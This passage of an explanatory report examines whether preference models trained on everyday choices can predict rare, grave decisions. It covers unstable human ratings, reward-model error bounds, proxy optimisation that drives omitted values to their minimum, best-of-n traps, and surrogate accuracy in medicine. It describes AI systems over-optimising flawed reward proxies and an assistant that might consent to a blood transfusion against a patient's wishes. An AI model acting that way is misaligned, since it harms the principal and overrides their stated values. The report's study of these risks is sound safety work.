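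An assistant with no record of its principal's high-stakes choices could ask about hypothetical ones, but the answers may not match what the principal would do. In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that a machine was about to give a painful shock to a cage of five mice, unless they pressed a button to send the shock to a cage with one mouse. (No mouse received a shock.) Other participants only imagined this situation. Of the people who believed it was real, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who imagined it said they would. Answers to a set of standard hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press the button in the real version. Because different people faced the real and imaginary versions, the gap does not show how many individuals would have changed their answer.

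These experiments involve modest sums of money and mice, and none comes close to what Anna faces in hospital. In all of them, the direction of a weight is much safer to carry over than its size. People preferred more money, fewer deaths and fewer suffering mice in every condition, but how much of one they would give up for another varied with the method and the stakes.

### Changing answers about kidneys

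People do not always give the same answer, even when the question and the stakes stay the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs appeared in every session. In the larger of the two studies, all but five of the 52 participants changed an answer at least once. People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and about 86–88% of the time on the three controversial ones.

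This inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability s, and nothing that the model can observe explains the exceptions. The best strategy is to predict the usual answer every time, which is right with probability s. Two answers from that person on different days agree with probability

s² + (1 − s)²

At s = 0.86, a perfect model correctly predicts 86% of a person's answers, although the person's answers from two different days agree only 76% of the time.

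This limit can be hard to see in the overall score. If 95% of the choices in a log are easy, with a ceiling of 99%, and 5% are close calls, with a ceiling of 86%, the ceiling for the whole log is about 98%. Anna's assistant, which scores 97%, could be near that ceiling and still get at least 14% of close calls wrong.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With one type of model, models from two of the same person's sessions, held a few days apart, agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Much of the disagreement between a person's sessions comes from fitting each model to only 60 choices. When the researchers simulated participants who followed fixed rules without error, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. The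 models of different people were less noisy because they used data from all of each person's sessions, so the 80% and 73% figures are not directly comparable.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found that some people change their answers more than others. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. These rates reflect more inconsistency than they seem to, because the researchers identify the "usual" answer after seeing the results. Even someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would, on average, depart from their more frequent answer only 34% of the time.

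Keswani and colleagues divided participants according to how often they changed their answers and how much the models of their separate sessions differed. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Among the 153 who were unstable on both, the weights shifted considerably from session to session. Models fitted to these people individually had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the stable group. Models fitted to three of the four sessions the researchers tested became less accurate over time.

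The choices alone make it hard to tell whether a change in how someone chooses matters. A person who starts using fewer features may be tired, in which case the assistant should probably ignore the later answers, or may have worked out what they care about, which makes the later answers the better guide. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports that two interview participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants were relevant. A log of their choices would record only that they had switched patients, without the reasoning that led them to switch.

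A model can describe a group better than it predicts any of its members. In *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, Sifar and Srivastava had 58 people choose between gambles and safe payments, then repeat some of the problems a week or two later. The share of people who took each gamble correlated .85 between the two occasions. Published papers report correlations as high as .95 between models' predictions and such shares. Sifar and Srivastava call this precision illusory, but their .85 benchmark is too strict because both sessions contain noise. A model that gave the true share for each gamble would have a correlation of about √.85, or .92, with either session.

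Their results for individuals are more relevant to a personal assistant. When people repeated choices, they agreed with their own earlier ones at .32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two models fitted to the same experiment reached at most .14. So people's inconsistency was only part of the problem, and a better model of each person could have predicted more.

### Unstable ratings in AI training

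Reward models inherit the same problem from the people whose ratings they are trained on. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters have a preference before deciding how to combine their ratings. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training language models with a reward model. In the PRISM data, they found 44 cases where one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

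The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning the person had no real opinion. They attributed another 14 to preference construction. In one of these, a person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not show that most ratings in PRISM are meaningless.

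The wording of a request also affected the ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI system are. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests that meant the same thing, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

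Such errors might not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the consistent ones aren't necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

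An assistant can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI developers should study how their systems influence what people come to want, instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. Suppose Ben's assistant always lists the cheapest hotel first, and Ben usually takes the first one. The weight on price estimated from his log will grow, and the model's held-out accuracy will rise. That accuracy would come partly from the assistant's influence, so the weight on price might be wrong for choices Ben makes without the assistant.

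### When there is a settled preference to find

In a 1991 paper on measuring values, subtitled "Is there anything in there?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about how people answer questions about what they value. At one end, people have a ready answer to almost any such question. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out everything else when asked. He thought ready answers were more likely when an issue is familiar, its consequences are few and certain, and the person has experienced them before. Buying groceries meets all of these conditions, and choosing a cancer treatment usually meets none. But Fischhoff also listed personal importance, which gives people a reason to think about an issue in advance. Anna, for example, has had many years and the help of a whole community to decide about blood.

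Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that researchers had taken the idea that people construct their preferences too far. People can have a lasting disposition to like something before they have met it. Someone who has never thought about pillow firmness may not know whether they want a "medium" pillow, and a misleading label could easily sway them in the shop. After a few nights, they find out which pillow suits them. On this view, the experiments show that context affects people's answers when they don't yet know their own preferences, but those people could still have stable preferences that experience would reveal.

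This seems right for pillows, and probably for much of a log of everyday choices, where a person tries things and returns to what they like. It gives less support to predictions about a choice that someone makes only once. Carla may have a stable disposition toward an operation, but if she can discover how she feels only by living with the result, neither she nor her assistant can learn it from that experience before she decides.

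Reversals are less of a problem for compact models when the options differ clearly in value. Researchers who study reversals deliberately choose options that are close in value, since these are the easiest to reverse. In the kidney studies, people were almost perfectly consistent when one patient had most of the advantages. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers to controversial pairs were less stable when the person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores. A modeller can therefore measure a person's weights in several ways and rely on a prediction if every set of weights produces it.

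The student with the two bets treated a percentage point as worth about 10 points of prize when he named prices and more than 18 when he chose. If the long shot's prize had been 900 points instead of 1,600, the safe bet would have won at any rate above 500 / 66.7 = 7.5, so both sets of weights would have favoured it. The same check on a high-stakes choice would show whether the uncertainty about the weights matters. That uncertainty would often matter, because the options left after a person rules out the clearly inferior ones tend to be close.

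Modellers can also let the weights change with the situation. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, assume that one person's shifting preferences vary along only a few dimensions. They trained language models on opposite answers to the same dilemma, such as a cautious one and a bold one. A small model trained on both sides picked the option that matched a requested preference 85% of the time, while versions trained on one side reached at most 63%. This shows that one model can represent conflicting preferences. But the researchers told the model which preference to follow, and the hard part of predicting a rare choice is knowing whether the person will be cautious or bold.

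### What counts as a correct prediction

Suppose Carla has a tumour that doctors can treat with surgery or radiotherapy. She will choose surgery if the hospital's leaflet says that 90% of patients survive it, but radiotherapy if the leaflet says that 10% die from surgery. Experiments have repeatedly found that such changes of wording affect people's choices. Whether a model that predicts surgery is right then depends on the leaflet, unless the modeller judges the prediction by some standard other than the choice she makes.

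One standard is the choice Carla actually makes, which is easy to check and leaves the decision with her. A model that includes the leaflet's wording as an input could meet this standard perfectly. But if the assistant books the treatment on her behalf, Carla never reads a leaflet, so there is no choice to match. The assistant would have to predict what she would have chosen, and it could get either answer depending on which wording it assumed.

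Another is the choice Carla would endorse on reflection. Someone could show her both wordings, explain that they describe the same risk, and ask again. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise by calling a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. Carla's choice would clearly be suspect if she thought the two leaflets described different operations.

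Misunderstandings of that kind are the easiest to detect. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues found that testing for them reliably identified improvable choices but missed many. Two broader methods gave conflicting results. One, which checks for the same pattern of choices in similar problems that have a right answer, implied that people's caution about small risks was improvable. The other, which treats low confidence as a warning sign, implied that the absence of caution was improvable. People often reported low confidence because they were nearly indifferent or unsure of the outcome, without thinking they had chosen badly. An assistant should therefore be wary of discarding choices from a log just because the principal seemed unsure.

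Reflection might not produce a single answer either. The student with the two bets was satisfied with both his prices and his choices, and the people in the kidney interviews changed their views because they had to give reasons. If Carla's conclusion depends on which considerations her doctor raises first, then she is constructing a preference when she reflects, too.

The third standard is what Carla said in advance. It protects her from the influence of a badly worded leaflet or panic, and she can state it before anyone knows which answer will be convenient. But an advance statement usually answers a hypothetical question. Holt and Laury's participants were no more cautious with large imaginary payments than with small real ones, and many would have mispredicted their choices when the large payments were real. A later section looks at how well advance decisions about treatment hold up.

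The three standards probably agree for Anna. She has decided to refuse red cells, would refuse them in hospital, and would stand by this after discussing it. A prediction about her can be plainly right or wrong, even though her log provides no basis for making one.

Anyone who tests a model on people like Carla has to decide what counts as a correct prediction before looking at the predictions. Suppose that 20 out of 100 test questions get opposite answers depending on the wording. If the tester counts a prediction as correct when it matches either answer, the model gets all 20 right automatically. If the tester scores each prediction against the answer to one wording, picked at random, the model gets about 10 right. The first method therefore adds about 10 percentage points to the model's accuracy without improving its predictions. A more informative test would ask each question in both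 wordings, score the model on the 80 questions with a consistent answer, and report the other 20 separately.

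## From prediction error to loss

Step 5 of the inference is that the model's remaining errors cause little loss. Accuracy cannot show whether this is true, because it weights every error equally.

Suppose Ben can use either of two models, and each everyday error causes a loss of 1 unit. One model is 97% accurate. It makes 300 errors in 10,000 choices, all of them everyday ones, so its total loss is 300 units. The other is 99.9% accurate. It gets every everyday choice right but ignores his peanut allergy, so it is wrong in the 10 choices where peanuts come up. If each peanut error causes a loss of 100 units, the more accurate model's total loss is 1,000 units. If each causes a loss of 20, its total loss is 200 and it is the better choice. The two models have equal total losses when each peanut error causes a loss of 30 units, and Ben can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the actual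 loss is higher or lower than that.

### The loss from one decision

An error in a model's scores causes regret only if it changes which option scores highest. Suppose two flats are worth 10 and 7 to Carla. A model that scores them 8 and 7.5 is wrong about both but still picks the better one. A model that scores them 7 and 7.5 picks the worse one, and Carla loses 3.

If no score is wrong by more than e, the regret is at most 2e, however many options there are. At worst, the best option's score is e too low and the chosen option's score is e too high. This bound requires a limit on the largest error, but modellers usually know only the average error.

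A model's average error is enough to put a limit on the average loss, because the regret from a choice can't exceed the sum of the errors on its options. If Ben's model is off by 0.1 units per option on average, and he always chooses between two options, he loses at most 0.2 units per choice on average. This is a good reason to trust compact models with small, frequent choices such as groceries.

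The guarantee has two conditions. The errors must be measured in units of what is at stake, which most logs do not record. The assistant must also keep encountering the same kinds of options in the same proportions as in the data. An assistant that searches for the option its model scores highest breaks the second condition, because the search favors options that the model overrates.

### How small the average error has to be

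In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error in a learned reward model guarantees a low loss for a system that optimises it. They use the following quantities.

- R is the true reward for each action in each situation, and R̂ is the model's estimate of it.
- D gives the share of the training data that covers each pairing of a situation with an action.
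- ε is the largest average error allowed, as a fraction of the range of rewards: E_D[ |R̂ − R| / range R ] ≤ ε.
- L is the regret we are willing to tolerate, on a scale where the best possible policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has 1. (A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation.)

They call D *safe* if every R̂ that meets the error limit leads to a regret below L. If the data cover every pairing at least occasionally, a small enough ε always makes them safe. It is sufficient that

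ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range J / range R) × min D × L

J is the total reward a policy earns, γ is the discount factor, and min D is the rarest pairing's share of the data. The researchers also show that the limit is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

The terms in γ, J and R together can never exceed 1/√2, so we can use that value as the most favourable case. If the rarest pairing has a probability of one in a million and the tolerated regret is 0.1, the condition becomes

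ε < 0.000001 × 0.1 / √2 ≈ 0.00000007

The average error must therefore be below about 7 in 100 million. The requirement is so strict because an average weights each error by how often the case appears. A model could be wrong by the entire range of rewards on a one-in-a-million case and add only one millionth of that range to its average error.

In practice, a modeller is more likely to fix a target first, such as an average error of 1%. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed target, some realistic data distributions are unsafe. Anna's admission form shows why. Suppose the form comes up once in 10,000 choices, and that getting each everyday choice right is worth 1 unit to her, while leaving the box blank is worth 2,000. A model that is perfect except that it scores ticking the box slightly above leaving it blank has an average error of at most about 0.01%, a hundredth of the target.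 An assistant that follows this model loses 2,000 of the 11,999 units at stake, a regret of 0.17. Anna would object to putting any number on the blank box, but a larger one would only increase the regret. If the target were stricter, a rarer form would have the same effect.

Adding more admission forms to the data would fix this particular error, but there may be too many others. With a target of 1%, every possible dataset is unsafe if there are more than 100 separate ways of going badly wrong, because at least one of them must get less than 1% of the data. An assistant could consent to blood on Anna's behalf in a web form, a phone call, a chat with a receptionist or a clause of an insurance contract, each in many wordings and languages.

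Developers who train language models with human feedback usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. Fluri and colleagues prove that even with this penalty, the data can still be unsafe if every situation has some bad action that the starting model is very unlikely to take.

These are all worst-case results. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one harmful reward model meets the error limit, however unlikely training is to produce it. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri writes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many of the errors seen in practice come from this mechanism. That is a fair reason not to treat the figure of 7 in 100 million as a practical requirement. In Anna's case, though, most sensible methods would produce the harmful model from her log.

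### When the model leaves a value out

Fluri and colleagues allow any kind of error. Truncation causes a specific kind, in which the model is right about some of what a person values and omits the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a system optimises such a model. They make four main assumptions.

- The principal values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
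- Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The system gradually changes the world to raise a *proxy*, a score that depends on only some of the attributes, until the proxy can go no higher.

They prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

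Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The last two are hard to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. The sum of the squares of the four attributes cannot exceed 100. The table shows what happens as the system optimises the proxy, assuming no attribute can fall below 0.

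| Each attribute in the proxy | Each omitted attribute | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the site starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the second row it lowers the true value, and the last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 while lowering the true value by 1.9. The loss stops there only because the attributes cannot go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true value can end up below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. One sufficient condition is that each attribute has diminishing returns.

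The same thing could happen if Anna's assistant searched for a hospital by price, waiting time and safety record. Operating without transfusions can take extra preparation and equipment, so the search would favour hospitals that save money and time by skipping them, even though nothing in the model counts against Anna's refusal of transfusions. Leaving a value out of the model does harm only when that value conflicts with the ones included. If the hospitals that were best at avoiding transfusions were also cheap and quick, the same search would serve her well.

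Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work under some further assumptions. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. This is difficult because the system must avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

The other is to let the principal replace the proxy regularly. Replacement alone is not enough, because a system could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacted. The researchers therefore assume that the system wastes nothing, and lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for gains in the proxy. The principal is then guaranteed to improve the outcome by always choosing the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resources, as long as the system moves slowly enough between updates. In the table, revenue and engagement are the right choice until all four attributes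 reach 5.0, when the principal should stop the system.

Combining the remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest returns, and the system holds everything else fixed. This is encouraging for compact models, since even a two-attribute proxy can be enough if someone who knows the principal's full values keeps updating it. But updating works only when the principal can see the effects of one step before the next, so it would not help with a transfusion.

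### Is value fragile?

Including every attribute would not completely remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that include everything the principal values but trade it off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy always leads to an outcome where improving one attribute would worsen another, but it can be any such outcome, including the one the principal likes least. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and could end up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all. A model with all of Dev's considerations but the wrong weights would have the same problem.

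Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a world that can vary continuously, no limit on how often a proxy is badly wrong can rule out disaster. Their proxy matches the principal's true values except for a narrow spike at the worst possible outcome. If the spike is thin enough, the proxy meets any such limit, but a powerful optimiser will eventually find the spike. The researchers note that this proxy is not natural, and that they prove only that it exists, not how likely training is to produce it. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal version of the paper, adds that limiting the largest error would exclude the worst proxies, which fits the 2e guarantee above, but argues that such a limit is probably infeasible to enforce.

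These proofs are part of a longer dispute. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost all of our values could still be worthless if one were missing. For example, a mind that lacked only our dislike of boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. Katja Grace doubts that small errors are so destructive. She argues that Yudkowsky's examples leave out a value entirely, whereas a machine-learning model of human values might be slightly wrong in many places without missing anything important, just as a learned model of faces rarely omits the nostrils. She also thinks much depends on whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence.

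In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a nearly worthless world if a system optimises them extremely hard. But he argues that developers do not need to build such systems. An AI that follows instructions and rejects certain kinds of action can be safe with much less accurate values.

Grace's reply is weaker for a truncated model than for a flexible one, because truncation works by leaving things out entirely. Carlsmith's argument fits Anna's case well, because a rule against consenting to a blood transfusion on her behalf would protect her even if the rest of the model were crude. But someone would have to know that she needs the rule.

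A personal assistant is also a much weaker optimiser than the systems in this dispute. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the claim that every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation, which may vary by goal, from the stronger claim that a single level is dangerous for all wrong goals. If only the weaker claim is true, a modeller has to find out how much optimisation a particular model can undergo before it becomes dangerous.

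### Accuracy and results in experiments

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimising it. Nobody can observe people's true reward function, so the researchers trained 10 reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true preferences and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs.

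The researchers then optimised a language model, Llama 3 8B, for each imperfect copy in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. They measured success by how much of the achievable improvement the language model gained, according to the "true" preferences.

Reward models' accuracy had a rank correlation of .75 with success for best-of-n and .61 for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems a little harsh, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different results. In some cases, more optimisation hardly ever reduced the true reward, while in others it clearly did. The correlations might also be lower in practice, because these models differed only in their label noise.

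Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most, because optimisation favours those answers. In their analysis, the starting model's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and training multiplies the probability of an answer with score u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β), where a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

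Two faulty reward models both rank every answer in the better half above every answer in the worse half, but one reverses the order within the better half and the other reverses it within the worse half. With β at 0.1, the paper's formula gives these results.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.90 |
| Worse half reversed | 75% | 0.90 |
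| Better half reversed | 75% | 0.60 |

The average quality before training is 0.50. Training works almost as well as with a perfect reward model when the worse half is reversed, but most of the improvement disappears when the better half is reversed, although the accuracy is the same in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with rubrics, which are lists of yes/no criteria for a good answer to a particular question. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged which answers were really better. It then refined some of the rubrics by comparing pairs of answers, from either a good model or a great one, and adding criteria that distinguished them. The researchers used the rubrics to train a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The last column shows how often the trained model beat a stronger version, Qwen3-8B, on health questions.

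| Answers used to refine the rubrics | Accuracy on weaker answers | Accuracy on stronger answers | Wins after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 69.8% | 47.9% | 34.4% |

The researchers counted ties as errors, and two strong answers can easily meet the same criteria, so the 40.3% does not mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. In the rows for one pair, which are the most informative, the good pair helped more with weaker answers, while the great pair helped more with stronger ones and led to the better trained model. Accuracy on stronger answers therefore matters, but it does not fully explain the wins, because the last row has the most wins without the highest accuracy on those answers. Because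 GPT-4.1 was both author and judge, the wins measure how well the rubrics captured its preferences, which may differ from people's.

Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted success in reinforcement learning when the test compared high-ranked answers with middling ones. For best-of-n, which optimises less aggressively, comparing middling answers with low-ranked ones predicted success better. A test on ordinary pairs may therefore be adequate for an assistant that optimises only a little.

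### Choosing from a short menu

The danger is much smaller when an assistant picks from a few ordinary options. Suppose the values of most options follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model scores these options perfectly. One option in 10,000 is a trap, worth −100, that the model scores above everything else. The assistant looks at some options at random and takes the one with the highest score.

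| Options considered | Chance that one is a trap | Average value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.4% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | −6.6 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −62 |

With four options, the assistant almost never encounters a trap and gets more than half of the best average value in the table, but it usually picks a trap when there are 10,000. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model can improve results at first but make them worse once n is too large.

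Their framework also limits how much larger the error can be on the option the assistant picks, whatever the pattern of errors. When the assistant considers four options, the average error on its pick is at most 1.5 times the model's root-mean-square error on randomly drawn options. When it considers 10,000, the average error can be up to 71 times as large. The condition from Fluri and colleagues loosens even more when there are few options. If an assistant only ever chooses among the same four options, and each makes up a quarter of the data, an average error of about 0.018 is low enough to keep regret within a tolerated 0.1. That is 250,000 times the error allowed when the rarest case is one in a million.

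An assistant that has to search widely can reduce the danger by choosing less greedily. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of options. In the example above, picking from the top 10% would limit the chance of a trap to about 1 in 1,000, however many options the assistant searched. The average choice would be worth about 1.65. Huang and colleagues developed a different method that does not get worse as the number of options grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens (2025)* finds that a softer version of best-of-n can help when the reward model is poor.

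The menu has to be ordinary as well as short. An assistant that ranks 10,000 hotels and then chooses among the top four has still searched all 10,000, and any bad hotel it mistakenly ranks near the top will be on the shortlist.

Having few options also gives no protection when the situation itself is rare. For example, Anna's admission form offers only two options, and the assistant did not search for either of them.

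## Testing on rare choices

The most direct way to check the inference is to collect high-stakes choices, have the model predict them, and count the errors. This is hard to do well because an ordinary sample contains very few such choices.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of Anna's choices is high-stakes, and a tester scores her assistant's model on 10,000 choices picked at random. About 10 of them will be high-stakes. If the model gets all 10 right, it may be excellent, but a model that is wrong on a quarter of high-stakes choices would still have about a 6% chance of doing the same.

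A model with an error rate of e predicts n independent choices correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out an error rate if it would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| High-stakes choices, all predicted correctly | Highest error rate not ruled out | Random choices needed to find that many |
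|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 59,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 299,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 3 million |

A random test needs 299 high-stakes choices to show an error rate below 1%, provided the model predicts all of them correctly. Anna's log grows by about 5,000 choices a year, but so few are high-stakes that the test would take her 60 years. If the model makes a single error, the test needs 473 high-stakes choices.

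These numbers hold only if each choice is an independent test. A tester could write 300 versions of the admission form, but a model that gets one right will probably get most of the others right. If 300 choices cover 30 topics, with 10 on each, and results within a topic have a correlation of 0.5, they give only about as much information as 55 independent choices. A model with a perfect score could still have a true error rate of about 5%.

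Pooling choices from many people is quicker, since 299 patients can each supply one grave choice. But the result is an average over patients. If 1 person in 200 refuses blood, a model that predicts consent for everyone has a 22% chance of a perfect score on 299 patients, because that is the chance that none of them refuses.

### Sampling and weighting by stakes

A tester can avoid most of this work by deliberately looking for high-stakes choices. Suppose the test has 300 everyday choices and 300 high-stakes ones, and the model predicts 97% of the everyday choices and 80% of the high-stakes ones correctly. The combined score of 88.5% misstates the model's overall accuracy for Anna, because far fewer than half of her choices are high-stakes. Weighting each group by how often such choices occur gives an accurate overall score of 96.98%, but the tester should report the two groups separately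 because that figure hides the 80%.

How the tester finds the grave choices biases the result. As noted earlier, a search misses choices that are grave only for one person, such as Anna's birthday cake, and real records leave out situations that people avoid. Invented cases can fill the gap, but people may not do what they say they would.

Splitting the results more finely also makes it more likely that some categories will look unusually weak or strong by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of choice, and the tester reports 20 categories with 10 choices in each. There is a 77% chance that at least one category will show an accuracy of 70% or lower. A tester who picks out the worst or best category after seeing the results would be mistaking luck for a real weakness or strength. Fixing the categories in advance prevents this kind of selection, but the results for small categories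 remain noisy.

A third approach is to weight each error by its cost:

expected loss per choice = Σ (share of choices × error rate × cost of an error)

The total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from each kind of choice. Suppose Ben's model is wrong on 3% of everyday choices and 20% of choices that involve peanuts, and that he loses 1 unit for each everyday error and 100 for each peanut error. Over 10,000 choices, 10 of which involve peanuts, his expected loss is about 300 units from everyday errors and 200 from peanut errors. But about one in seven random tests of that size would contain no peanut errors and would put the total near 300 instead of 500.

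Combining the methods gives a steadier estimate. If the tester collects 1,000 peanut choices and divides the result by 100, the estimated loss from peanuts is 200 units, plus or minus about 13. The remaining bias comes from the loss assigned to each error, which someone has to choose. Peanuts account for 20 units of the total if each peanut error is assigned 10 units, and 2,000 if it is assigned 1,000. If the tester publishes the error rates beside the weighted total, readers can apply their own values.

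### How well relatives predict treatment wishes

Medicine has decades of evidence on predicting rare, grave choices. When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors often ask a relative or another chosen person, called a surrogate, what the patient would have wanted. To test surrogates, researchers describe the same hypothetical illness to the patient and the surrogate separately. The patient says which treatments they would accept, and the surrogate predicts the patient's answers.

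The main review of these tests, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covers 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted 68% of the patients' answers correctly. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin.

The review also found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. Individual studies have mixed findings. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient talk about their values, and another that linked earlier discussions to higher accuracy. In the first of the two, accuracy averaged 63% but ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario,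 so the average was a poor guide to accuracy on any one decision.

Predictions can also be highly accurate because most patients give the same answer, even if the surrogate knows nothing about the individual. In a study of stroke treatment with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs answered questions about a clot-dissolving drug, a clot-removal procedure, and a clinical trial. The table compares the surrogates' accuracy with that of a rule that predicts the most common answer for everyone.

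| Choice | Surrogates correct | Commonest answer correct | Patients with the rarer answer whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Removal procedure or drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Clinical trial or drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

The rule beats the surrogates in every row without using any information about the patient. This is good evidence for compact models, because it shows that a grave choice can still be easy to predict. But the rule identifies none of the patients in the last column, whose choices a personal assistant would have to get right. The study also reports kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and runs from 0 at chance to 1 for perfect agreement. For the choice with 96% accuracy, kappa was 0.18.

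### A single rule for everybody

If most patients want the same thing in the same situation, a formula might replace the surrogate. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a one-factor model. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. They took the rule from published surveys of Americans and tested it on scenarios from the studies of surrogates.

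The rule ignores who the patient is, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, while the surrogates, who knew the patient best, were right in 78.4% of the same cases. This may be the strongest result in favour of compact models on high-stakes choices.

However, the scenarios suited the rule. Shalowitz and colleagues left out health states that the surveys had not covered. Surrogates scored 78% on the remaining scenarios, compared with 68% overall, so the researchers suspect that these scenarios were easier than average. Many scenarios also gave no probability of recovery, so the researchers had to decide whether a phrase such as "unlikely" counted as good or bad news.

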